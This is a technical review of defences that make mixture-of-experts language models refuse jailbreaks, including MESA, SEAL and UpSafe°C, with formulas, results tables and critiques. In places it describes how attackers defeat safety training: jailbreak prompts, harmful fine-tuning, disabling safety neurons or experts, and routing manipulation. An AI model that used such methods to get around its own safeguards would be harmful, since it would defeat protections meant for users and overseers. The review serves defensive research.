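Suppose two experts, one early and one late, both run 5 percentage points more often on jailbreaks, on average. An expert needs a score of 20 points to be picked. The early expert's score varies between batches with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the late expert's with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the early expert passes in about 16 percent of batches, so it has a 97 percent chance of being picked at least once in 20 batches. The late expert would have to score 7.5 standard deviations above its average, which practically never happens.

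Liang and colleagues interpret the variation as meaningful, suggesting that different jailbreak prompts strongly activate different early experts and that the effects cancel in the average. This is plausible because routing in the first layers depends heavily on the individual words. If so, the score mostly detects unusual wording, and harmless prompts with strange wording might activate the same experts. Computing the score on harmless requests written in the style of each jailbreak would show whether it detects harmful content or only unusual wording.

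The paper also argues that different jailbreaks share their safety-critical experts. For each pair of jailbreaks, it divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on either list, and gets 0.31 to 0.38, about five times the 0.07 expected by chance. The chance figure assumes that every expert in the model is equally likely to be picked. If the lists come from averaged scores, that figure is about right and the overlap is real. But if they come from single batches, nearly all the picks fall in the same four layers, which hold 256 experts. Two random lists of 128 from those layers would have 64 experts in common out of 192, an overlap of 0.33. The jailbreaks would then share layers, but there would be little evidence that they share particular experts. Weak sharing would fit the weak transfer in the main results.

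Liang and colleagues tested whether the repaired experts cause the refusals. In the necessity test, harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31 without the repaired experts. In the sufficiency test, the repaired experts raised it from 0.10 to 0.74. These large effects are much better evidence of causation than a difference in how often experts run. If both tests used the same jailbreak, the repaired experts account for roughly 70 to 77 percent of the total gain of 0.90, and the rest depends on other changes such as the retrained router.

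The tests show that the retrained experts carry the new refusals, but not that the score found the right experts to retrain, because randomly chosen experts taught to refuse would probably pass the same tests. A more informative comparison for OLMoE would be to retrain all 256 experts in the first four layers without computing any scores. If that worked as well as RASA, RASA's advantage over random selection would come from training in those layers rather than from which experts it finds.

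### The comparison with SteerMoE and SafeMoE

In the same experiments, SteerMoE raised OLMoE's harmlessness by only 0.03 on each jailbreak and Qwen3's by only 0.02 to 0.04. This fits the view that routing can't make a model refuse if its experts haven't learned to, but the comparison gives RASA an unfair advantage.

RASA's near-perfect scores are on jailbreaks it was trained on, while SteerMoE, as Fayyaz and colleagues designed it, finds its experts using plain harmful questions, not jailbreaks. On unseen jailbreaks, RASA's average gain over the original models was 0.07, compared with 0.03 for SteerMoE. Most of RASA's remaining lead comes from the two large gains on DeepInception. Liang and colleagues also describe SteerMoE as suppressing experts linked to unsafe answers. For safety, Fayyaz and colleagues only promoted experts linked to refusal, so the version in this comparison may not be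 the one they recommend. SteerMoE still has a practical advantage because it left over-refusal and general ability almost unchanged and an operator can switch it off.

SafeMoE predictably doesn't improve much on jailbreaks, because Kim and colleagues designed it to stop fine-tuning from weakening a model that already refuses. If nobody has fine-tuned the model on harmful data, the penalty has little drift to correct, and the model remains as vulnerable to jailbreaks as before. RASA, by contrast, is designed for attackers who can only send prompts. Its high scores on jailbreaks don't show whether the repaired experts would still refuse after harmful fine-tuning, which is the problem SafeMoE addresses.

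## Should safety be spread over many experts or placed in one that always runs?

Steering promotes a few routed experts, SafeMoE preserves the route to them, and RASA retrains some of them. All three can fail if an attacker finds a way to disable those experts or a prompt that avoids them. In a lay summary of *MESA*, its developers warn that bypassing a handful of experts would be enough to defeat a model's safety training.

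MESA (ICML 2026) trains 10 to 15 percent of the routed experts to refuse harmful requests, so the router is unlikely to bypass all of them when such a request arrives. SEAL (Meng et al.) instead trains the shared experts, which routing cannot bypass because they run on every token.

### Which experts MESA trains

MESA first ranks the experts by how often the router selects them. Its developers measured this on 1,000 prompts, half from a safety dataset and half from a general instruction dataset, and then fine-tuned different groups of experts. Training the experts that run often on safety prompts did little damage but also helped little, apparently because they already produced refusals. Training the experts that rarely run on safety prompts damaged the model's general abilities, and so did training those that rarely run on general prompts.

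The developers concluded that the best candidates lie somewhat below the top of the ranking, in what the *MESA* slides call the shoulder region. If $f$ is an expert's position in the ranking, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used, the cost of training it is

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + \alpha)(100 - f)^2}$$

The second factor shrinks to zero at the bottom of the ranking, so the cost there becomes very large. The first factor is smallest at the top, which also raises the cost there, but $\alpha$ reduces this effect. The developers set $\alpha$ to 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives the costs as multiples of the lowest expert cost.

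| Position in the ranking | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most used) | 1.28 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| 90 | 23 | 20 |
| 99 | 2,151 | 1,809 |

The function penalizes experts at both ends of the usage ranking, but very unequally. On DeepSeek, the penalty for the most used expert is only 28 percent above the lowest penalty for any expert, while the penalty for an expert near the bottom is thousands of times higher than the lowest. In practice, the function mostly discourages training rarely used experts.

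### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that studies problems such as how to supply several shops from several warehouses at the lowest total price, when each journey has its own price. In MESA, the goods are shares of the routing, and $C$ corresponds to the price of a journey when a share is given to an expert.

A plan that minimised cost alone would crowd everything onto the cheapest experts and ignore how the model normally uses them. MESA therefore adds a penalty for departing from the observed usage:

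$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{U}(r, c)} \Big( \langle \pi, C \rangle + \epsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{emp}}) \Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a table with one entry per expert, and $\langle \pi, C \rangle$ is the sum of each entry times its cost. $P_{\text{emp}}$ is the observed usage, and $\mathcal{U}(r, c)$ is the set of tables whose rows and columns add up to the fixed totals $r$ and $c$. A larger $\epsilon$ keeps $\pi$ closer to the observed usage. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the problem by multiplying each expert's observed usage by $e^{-C/\epsilon}$, then alternately rescaling the rows and columns until their sums match $r$ and $c$.

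MESA trains the experts with the largest entries in the plan. The developers chose the top 15 percent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, or about 250 of 1,664 experts, and the top 10 percent on Qwen3, or about 614 of 6,144. (SAFEx's control group on Qwen3 had 12.)

### Two targets for the router

The trained experts are useful only if harmful requests reach them, so MESA also trains the router. For each input, it computes target routing weights from the same trade-off between cost and familiarity, this time using the original model's routing weights $P_{\text{ref}}$ for that input as the reference. The target weights only have to add up to 1, so the solution is simple:

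$$\pi^*_i \propto P_{\text{ref},i}\; e^{-C_i/\epsilon}$$

This is the same as subtracting $C_i/\epsilon$ from each original logit before the softmax, so the target for a harmful request is the original router with a fixed penalty on each expert. The penalty closely resembles the bias that MASCing adds at run time, but training builds it into the router, and its size depends on how often an expert runs, not on what it does.

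In the four-expert layer from earlier, a harmful request had logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, and expert 3 narrowly missed selection. Suppose the four experts sit at positions 0, 50, 20 and 90 in the ranking. With DeepSeek's costs from the table above and $\epsilon = 1$, chosen for illustration, the target becomes:

| Expert | Cost | Original logit | Target logit | Original weight | Target weight |
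|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 23.3 | −1.0 | −24.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Expert 3 now outranks expert 2 and runs. For ordinary requests, MESA sets all the costs to zero, which makes the target equal to the original weights. In both cases the router's loss is the KL divergence between the target and the current routing weights:

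$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(x) \,\|\, P_\phi(x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss on safe answers, and it trains both the selected experts and the router. Only this term teaches refusal.

### What the theorems prove

The developers support the cost function with two theorems. The first concerns experts that the router rarely selects. If $p_i$ is the probability of routing to expert $i$ and $\Delta\phi$ is the change in the router's parameters, then shifting the routing distribution by a fixed amount requires

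$$\|\Delta\phi\|_2 \geq \Omega\big(p_i^{-1/2}\big)$$

which means at least some constant divided by the square root of $p_i$. An expert that is 100 times rarer would need a change ten times as large.

The proof assumes that logits respond to the parameters at a limited rate, and it replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation that is accurate only for small changes, whereas bringing a dormant expert into regular use is a large one. Suppose the router has a bias term for each expert, like $b_r$ in the standard router. Raising an expert's routing weight from 0.01 to 10 percent then takes an increase of about 7.0 in its bias, but the theorem's formula gives a minimum of 46, so the bound fails for changes of this size. The same appendix derives a second barrier that grows only logarithmically, which is consistent with this example. Starting from 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent,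 the bias must increase by 2.4. An expert that is a hundred times rarer is therefore about three times harder to bring into use in this example, not ten times.

The second theorem limits the damage to general abilities from changing one expert's parameters by $\Delta\theta_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mathcal{L}_g] \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\, \|\Delta\theta_i\|_2^2\; \bar{p}_i\, \Lambda_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the loss on general text, $\bar{p}_i$ is the expert's average use, and $\Lambda_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the expert's parameters change. The proof assumes the original training ended near a minimum of this loss and again uses a quadratic approximation.

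The developers conclude that rarely used experts are the worse choice, but this depends on their assumption that $\Lambda_i$ grows like $\bar{p}_i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ above 1 (a different $\gamma$ from the one in the training loss). The formula alone seems to favour rarely used experts, because a small $\bar{p}_i$ lowers the limit. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, the limit for an expert that handles 0.5 percent of tokens is ten times higher than for one that handles half of them, but if $\gamma$ is 0.5, it is ten times lower. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so the real damage could be small even where the limit is huge.

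Neither theorem covers refusal or shows that the shoulder region is the best place to train, so the evidence for MESA has to come from experiments.

### How much safer did MESA make models?

The developers trained both models on 30,000 examples, half about safety and half general. They compared MESA with ordinary fine-tuning, with GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method that ignores experts) and with their own version of SAFEx's repair method. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks modelled on real users' attempts, and Strata grades jailbreaks by the reasoning they require. Both scores are percentages of safe answers. The other columns give accuracy in mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500), programming (HumanEval, MBPP+) and science (GPQA).

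| Model and training | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP+ | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.4 | 70.5 | 56.0 | 24.8 | 42.1 | 46.2 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 92.0 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 30.8 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 64.0 | 59.1 | 28.2 | 37.8 | 44.4 | 24.2 |
| SAFEx | 64.0 | 81.0 | 63.5 | 24.2 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 25.3 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 95.0 | 66.1 | 28.8 | 42.1 | 45.6 | 22.2 |
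| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.3 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 90.6 | 92.1 | 75.6 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0 | 88.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 89.0 | 62.4 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 94.4 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 76.0 | 52.0 |
| SAFEx | 96.4 | 91.0 | 96.1 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 61.0 | 44.4 |
| MESA | 97.7 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 69.4 | 49.5 |

The introduction to *MESA* labels the 90.9 percent and several competitors' scores as Strata results, but the paper's main results table lists them under WildJailbreak. The figures here follow that table.

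On DeepSeek, MESA doubled the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak without a real loss on any other benchmark, while ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model's arithmetic. MESA's advantage is much less clear on Qwen3, where GRPO came within about 3 points of it on both safety benchmarks and scored higher on GPQA and the programming benchmark MBPP+. A method designed around experts may help most when the model starts out less safe and less capable.

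MESA might have done better than SAFEx simply because it changed more of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of spreading safety over many experts. The version of SAFEx in this comparison trained small LoRA adapters on the 15 most active experts, while MESA trained every parameter of several hundred experts.

The comparison may also make ordinary fine-tuning look worse than it should. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the answers in both halves of the data, while MESA's formula applies the language-modelling loss only to the safety half. Some of the fine-tuned model's loss of mathematical ability could therefore come from imitating the general answers rather than from learning to refuse.

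The most serious gap in MESA's evaluation is the lack of a test for over-refusal. In the RASA experiments, retraining randomly chosen experts also produced high safety scores, but the resulting models refused most harmless questions that looked sensitive. MESA's good scores on mathematics and programming don't rule out the same problem, because those questions don't look sensitive.

### Which part of MESA does the work?

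In an ablation, the developers trained different parts of the method separately.

| What they trained | DeepSeek, WildJailbreak | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Qwen3, WildJailbreak | Qwen3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 |
| Router only | 60.2 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| All experts | 83.0 | 8.3 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| Selected experts | 76.2 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 36.7 |
| Selected experts and router | 83.1 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 49.2 |
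| Full method, with routing targets | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

Training only the router raised DeepSeek's WildJailbreak score by 17 points to 60.2, compared with 90.9 for the full method. RASA's router phase alone, by contrast, never noticeably helped. The training signal may explain the difference, since RASA's router loss doesn't depend on the model's answer. The benefit wasn't reliable, though, because training only the router lowered Qwen3's Strata score from 88 to 78.

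Training Qwen3's selected experts with the router frozen reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 96.7 to 36.7 percent, so choosing experts by optimal transport did little to protect the model's mathematics. Adding router training and the routing targets restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. This is strange because the target for ordinary requests is the original route, which a frozen router should already follow fairly closely. Perhaps the retrained experts changed the hidden states so much that routers in later layers sent tokens elsewhere, and the targets corrected this. Or the targets may have led training to change the experts less. Measuring the routes and the parameter changes in both versions would help distinguish these explanations.

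The choice of experts mattered somewhat more in a separate comparison without routing targets. Taking experts from the middle of the ranking gave 59.0 on GSM8K for DeepSeek and 39.7 for Qwen3, compared with 61.0 and 49.2 for optimal transport. The developers didn't test randomly chosen experts, the control that posed a problem for RASA.

The penalty on the most used experts had a modest effect. On Qwen3, scores with two cost functions that omit it were 1 to 2 points lower on WildJailbreak and about 6 points lower on Strata. The Strata scores are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 prompts, so 6 points would be about 12 answers. On DeepSeek, three runs of MESA, each using a different sample of prompts to count expert usage, averaged 93.6 on WildJailbreak with a standard deviation of 3.0. Differences of a point or two between variants are therefore very weak evidence.

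It is still unclear whether safety needs to be spread so widely. Safety scores rose quickly when the developers trained a small share of the experts and then levelled off, so many of the additional experts contributed little. Spreading should matter more when some experts are unavailable. When the developers disabled the 5 or 10 experts most active on safety prompts, MESA kept higher safety scores than the original model and SAFEx in most cases. This is encouraging, but MESA had higher scores to begin with. It also resisted an attack that manipulates routing, but so did a model that had ordinary fine-tuning of all its parts.

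### Training only the shared experts

Meng and colleagues see a shared expert as a safety anchor that works whichever experts the router selects. They searched four models for neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons were less dense in shared experts, at 63 to 89 percent of their density in routed experts. The case for training shared experts is therefore that they always run, not that they hold more of the existing safety behaviour.

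SEAL adds LoRA adapters to every shared expert and freezes everything else. It trains between 0.06 and 0.25 percent of the model's parameters, and the finished adapters merge into the model, so they don't slow it down. The training data are 41,251 prompts, each with a safe answer $y_w$ and a harmful answer $y_l$. SEAL uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another:

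$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction shows how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the safe answer gains probability relative to the harmful one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model with its adapters switched off, so training doesn't need a second copy.

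### What SEAL++ protects

SEAL++ adds a penalty meant to stop this training from overwriting safety behaviour that the shared experts already have. It uses a matrix, $C_{\text{SE}}$, which Meng and colleagues call the safety module. Despite its name, multiplying by this matrix removes the safety neurons and keeps the rest, because its diagonal contains 0 for each safety neuron and 1 for every other neuron. The complement, $I - C_{\text{SE}}$, keeps only the safety neurons.

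If $BA$ is the change that an adapter makes to a weight matrix, the penalty for that adapter is

$$\big\|BA\,(I - C_{\text{SE}})\big\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared changes to weights connected to safety neurons. Suppose an expert has three neurons, the second is a safety neuron, and the update is (0.2, 0.5, −0.1). The penalised part is (0, 0.5, 0), so the penalty is 0.25. Changes to the other two neurons cost nothing. SEAL++ therefore discourages training from altering the old safety neurons and leaves it free to recruit new ones.

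The appendix describes a different matrix, which removes 32 directions in the hidden state instead of individual neurons. Both versions protect safety-related parts, but not exactly the same ones. The storage figures Meng and colleagues report fit the 32-direction version, so they may have run that one.

The penalty's effect depended on the model and the attack. In short training runs on Qwen1.5-MoE, varying the penalty's strength a thousandfold barely changed the attack success rate or general knowledge. On DeepSeekMoE, making the penalty ten times stronger cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 21.5 to 8.8 percent when the attacker had disabled safety neurons in the shared experts. The other attack success rates in that comparison changed by at most about 2 percentage points.

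### Guaranteed execution is not guaranteed refusal

A shared expert always runs, but the layer adds its output to that of the routed experts, which can outweigh it. In a simplified case, each contributes a number, and the model refuses when the total is positive. If the shared expert contributes 1 and the routed experts contribute −1.5, the total is −0.5 and the model complies. SEAL might raise the shared expert's contribution to 2, making the total 0.5, but a jailbreak that drives the routed experts' contribution to −3 would bring the total down to −1.

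The shared expert's contribution also depends on the hidden state it receives, which a jailbreak changes. Some models scale that contribution as well. *SafeStart* describes how Qwen1.5-MoE multiplies the shared expert's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that varies by token. If the gate is close to 0, the expert still runs but has almost no effect. Qwen1.5-MoE is one of SEAL's four test models, but Meng and colleagues' layer formula does not include the gate.

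*SafeStart* also gives evidence that ordinary shared experts can't maintain refusal alone. It tested models with fewer routed experts per token, leaving the shared experts running, and used a jailbreak that forbids the model to refuse. Cutting the routed experts from four to three on Qwen1.5-MoE raised harmful compliance from 46.6 to 65.0 percent. Cutting them from six to four on DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised it by 6.6 points. When people rather than a classifier labelled the answers, the increases were smaller, at 13.6 and 2.5 points, and the second could be due to chance. Two other models with shared experts showed no significant increase.

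Neither affected model renormalises its routing weights, so removing routed experts gives the shared experts a larger share of the output. Compliance still rose after the removal, and it also rose when the developers lowered the total weight of the routed experts without removing any. Giving a shared expert a larger share evidently doesn't help if it hasn't learned to refuse, and SEAL is designed to teach it to.

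### How much safer did SEAL make models?

The table shows attack success rates in percent with no defence, with SEAL and, in brackets, with SEAL++. Capability is average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 27.5 → 15.6 (13.1) | 66.4 → 57.5 (56.5) | 86.9 → 74.3 (72.5) | 49.9 → 49.5 (48.9) |
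| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 (9.9) | 70.1 → 46.8 (46.7) | 94.1 → 86.5 (87.5) | 43.9 → 43.4 (43.1) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 (1.8) | 53.6 → 33.8 (33.2) | 77.8 → 48.9 (58.5) | 61.5 → 60.8 (60.1) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 (1.7) | 31.9 → 24.0 (22.8) | 53.2 → 47.1 (33.8) | 69.6 → 69.2 (69.4) |

Training shared experts can greatly reduce harmful responses to plain harmful prompts. DeepSeekMoE's rate of harmful responses fell from 61.3 to 8.5 percent after training on 0.22 percent of its parameters. But its rate on jailbreaks fell only to 46.8 percent, even though the newly trained experts ran on every token. This test used a fixed set of 720 prompts that nobody had adapted to the defence.

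Harmful fine-tuning removed much of the protection. An attacker with the parameters can retrain the shared experts along with everything else, even though they always run. On every model, the defended version still complied less often than the original after the same attack, so SEAL leaves some resistance where SafeMoE offers none. That resistance was weak on DeepSeekMoE, which still had a compliance rate of 86.5 percent. The SEAL++ penalty had inconsistent effects after fine-tuning. Compared with SEAL, it lowered Qwen3.5's compliance rate by about 13 points and raised GLM's by about 10.

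Neither MESA's developers nor Meng and colleagues measured over-refusal. DPO rewards the safe answer to every prompt in a safety dataset, so a model could learn to refuse anything that resembles those prompts. This would hardly show up in the capability benchmark scores.

### When the attacker edits the routed experts

Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker who disables safety neurons only in the routed experts, which SEAL leaves untrained. The table shows the attack success rates afterwards.

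| Model | Harmful prompts, no defence | SEAL | SEAL++ | Jailbreaks, no defence | SEAL | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 39.4 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 67.1 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 74.2 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 88.1 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.0 | 25.5 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.9 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 38.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 |

On DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, this is good evidence for the anchor idea, because the shared experts kept the models refusing when the routed experts were damaged. On Qwen3.5, the defence backfired. The edit barely changed the undefended model, which went from 5.8 to 5.9 percent on harmful prompts, but it raised the SEAL version from 1.1 to 13.2 percent. GLM also became slightly more vulnerable to jailbreaks with SEAL than without it. (When the attacker combined the edit with harmful fine-tuning, the defended versions did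 better on all four models.)

Meng and colleagues point to the size of Qwen3.5's shared expert, which has 512 neurons compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. A small shared expert could explain why SEAL helps less, but not why it makes the model worse. They suggest that training the shared expert also disturbs the routing and activations that previously supported refusal. This is plausible because SEAL can alter the routes without modifying the routers, just as LoRA training of the attention layers did in the SafeMoE experiments.

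The density of safety neurons would not have predicted the problem with Qwen3.5. Its shared experts have 86 percent of the density of its routed experts, almost the same as the 88 percent in DeepSeekMoE, where SEAL worked very well. A developer who wants to use SEAL on a new model would need to run the editing test rather than rely on density.

### Do the two answers compete or combine?

Meng and colleagues compared training shared experts with training routed experts on Qwen1.5-MoE, using the same data and settings. For the routed experts, they trained the 3 or 10 with the highest safety scores. The parameter counts imply that these are numbers per layer, out of 60 routed experts. The table shows attack success rates before and after the attacker edited the weights of both kinds of expert.

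| Experts trained | Harmful prompts, intact | Harmful prompts, edited | Jailbreaks, intact | Jailbreaks, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 26.3 | 66.4 | 54.1 |
| 3 routed | 22.2 | 25.9 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| 10 routed | 18.8 | 27.0 | 63.7 | 50.0 |
| Shared | 13.1 | 16.6 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Shared and 3 routed | 8.2 | 4.8 | 61.8 | 48.1 |
| Shared and 10 routed | 8.9 | 4.9 | 62.8 | 49.9 |

Training the shared expert alone worked better than training 10 routed experts with four to five times as many trainable parameters. This is probably because a routed expert learns only from the tokens it receives, while the shared expert learns from all of them. After training, the gap in preference between safe and harmful answers was 5.3 with the shared expert and 3.3 with 3 routed experts. Training the shared expert also worked better with KTO, another training method. The attack success rate on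 harmful prompts was 11.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent after training routed experts.

This doesn't show that SEAL is better than MESA. Ten of 60 experts is about as broad a selection as MESA's, but Meng and colleagues chose the experts most active on safety prompts, which are poor candidates by MESA's criteria, and trained only small adapters. They also didn't train the router, and MESA lost much of its benefit without router training. Their ranking may also be flawed, since they describe the score as an average across layers. If they averaged experts with the same number, the ranking means little, because expert 7 in one layer has no particular relation to expert 7 in another.

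Joint training had mixed results. It worked best on harmful prompts, where the rate was 8.2 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for shared training alone. On jailbreaks it did worse than shared training, at 61.8 percent compared with 56.5. It also did worse when the attacker edited only one kind of expert, and slightly better when the attacker edited both kinds. Each figure comes from a single training run on one model, so the reversal could be partly noise, but nothing in the table suggests that combining the methods would help against jailbreaks.

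The 4.8 percent comes from training shared and routed experts together, although the abstract describes it as the result of adding SEAL to a router-level defence. Meng and colleagues leave combinations with router defences to future work. The figure may also overstate the benefit of joint training. Editing both kinds of expert lowered the undefended model's rate from 27.5 to 26.3 percent, although editing either kind alone raised it. Perhaps editing both damages the model enough to produce rambling answers, which the judge counts as non-compliance.

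The two approaches are therefore compatible and probably add to each other on plain harmful requests, but nobody has combined SEAL with MESA's choice of experts and routing targets. SEAL can't be used on models without a shared expert, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, unless the developer adds one.

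## Can experts be dedicated to safety, and the router trained to use them?

MESA and SEAL train experts that a model already has. A developer can instead add new experts, decide in advance what each one is for, and train the router to use them accordingly. This avoids much of the guesswork of inferring from activation counts whether an expert handles refusal, apologies or chemistry. But training still has to make each expert fit its assigned role and make the router send it the right requests.

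Three recent methods add experts to the model but give them very different roles. UpSafe°C adds experts that respond safely to harmful requests. An adapter-based method adds experts trained on harmful answers and relies on the router to obtain safe answers from them. REX adds experts to hold hazardous knowledge and removes them before release.

### UpSafe°C adds safety experts to a dense model

In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) turn three layers of a dense model into mixture-of-experts layers, a conversion known as upcycling. To choose the layers, they run 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless requests through the model and train a linear probe on each layer's hidden state at the last token. They convert the three layers whose probes have the lowest loss on held-out requests.

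The choice of layers affected how safely the model answered. In Llama-3.1-8B, converting layers 13, 17 and 18, which were selected with probes, produced a model that answered 90.8 percent of WildJailbreak prompts safely. Converting layers 8 to 10 instead gave 76.0 percent. Converting layers 13 to 15 gave 88.4 percent, which is six fewer safe answers than the probe-selected layers on this 250-prompt test.

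In each chosen layer, the original feed-forward network becomes the general expert, and three copies of it become safety experts. A new router selects two of these four experts for each token.

Training has two stages. In the first, Sun and colleagues set the general expert's logit to minus infinity, so the router has to choose among the safety experts. These experts and the router learn from safe answers to harmful requests, and a load-balancing loss keeps the three experts about equally busy. In the second stage, all the experts are frozen, the general expert becomes available again, and only the router learns, this time from harmful and harmless requests. Its extra loss is

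$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SG}} = -\big[\, y \log (p_1 + p_2 + p_3) + (1 - y) \log p_0 \,\big]$$

where $p_0$ is the general expert's routing weight, $p_1$ to $p_3$ are those of the safety experts, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If a harmful request gives the general expert a weight of 0.6, the loss is 0.92. If the weight falls to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. RASA's router loss only compares average routes, but this one tells the router which group each request belongs to.

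The table averages the results for six models, three of them reasoning models. The one-stage version adds the same experts but trains them and the router together.

| Version | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless questions answered, XSTest | Knowledge, mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 93.2% | 68.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA | 70.3% | 82.6% | 65.9 |
| Added experts, one stage | 67.0% | 84.1% | 70.0 |
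| UpSafe°C | 77.7% | 85.1% | 70.4 |

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because UpSafe°C trained between 56 and 91 times as many parameters. The one-stage version is a better control because it has the same structure and size as UpSafe°C. It scored 11 points lower on WildJailbreak, which is good evidence that assigning the roles in separate stages helps.

The threshold for counting an answer as safe is lenient. GPT-4o rated each answer's harm from 1 to 5, and Sun and colleagues counted everything below 5 as safe. UpSafe°C's score of 100 percent on two sets of plain harmful requests therefore means that no answer received the worst rating.

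Over-refusal also increased. Models declined 14.9 percent of XSTest questions, up from 6.8 percent, although Llama-3.1-8B's rate didn't rise. On OR-Bench Hard-1K, a harder set of harmless requests, UpSafe°C fully or partly refused 39.8 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for the original model and 40.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. About a quarter of UpSafe°C's refusals there were partial, so some of those answers may still have been useful.

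Sun and colleagues also show that the router favours safety experts on harmful requests and the general expert on MMLU questions. This is weak evidence that the router recognises harm, because MMLU's exam questions look very different from harmful requests. The more informative XSTest and OR-Bench results show that the model still often confuses sensitive wording with harm.

### How the safety temperature works

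The added experts give an operator something to adjust after training. The safety temperature $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 and adds opposite biases to the two groups of experts:

$$\Delta_i = \begin{cases} (0.5 - \tau)\, C & \text{for the general expert} \\ (\tau - 0.5)\, C/3 & \text{for each safety expert} \end{cases}$$

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_i + \Delta_i}{1.5^{\,1 - |2\tau - 1|} - 1 + \delta}\right)$$

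The constant $C$ sets the size of the biases, and the tiny number $\delta$ prevents division by zero. $\Delta$ works like the run-time biases that steer unmodified models. The divisor is largest at 0.5, which lets the experts mix, and close to zero at either end, where the leading expert produces almost all of the output.

Suppose that a request gives the general expert a logit of 1.0 and the safety experts 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With $C = 3$, chosen for illustration, the setting has these effects:

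| Safety temperature | General expert's logit with bias | Best safety expert's logit with bias | Divisor | General expert's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | almost 0 | practically 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 | almost 0 | 0 |

At 0.5, both biases are zero, so the setting favours neither group. But dividing by 0.5 doubles the logits, so the router still doesn't behave exactly as trained. Without the division, the general expert's share would be 62 percent.

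Across settings from 0 to 1, higher values generally made the models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless questions. The next table compares two settings. PAIR and ReNeLLM are jailbreak methods that weren't part of the training data.

| Model | Safety temperature | Safe, WildJailbreak | Safe, PAIR | Safe, ReNeLLM | Answered, XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 90.8% | 94% | 76% | 95.2% | 49.6 |
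| Llama-3-8B | 0.8 | 93.2% | 96% | 80% | 93.2% | 48.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.5 | 70.4% | 69% | 78% | 82.8% | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.8 | 86.4% | 77% | 83% | 79.2% | 75.6 |

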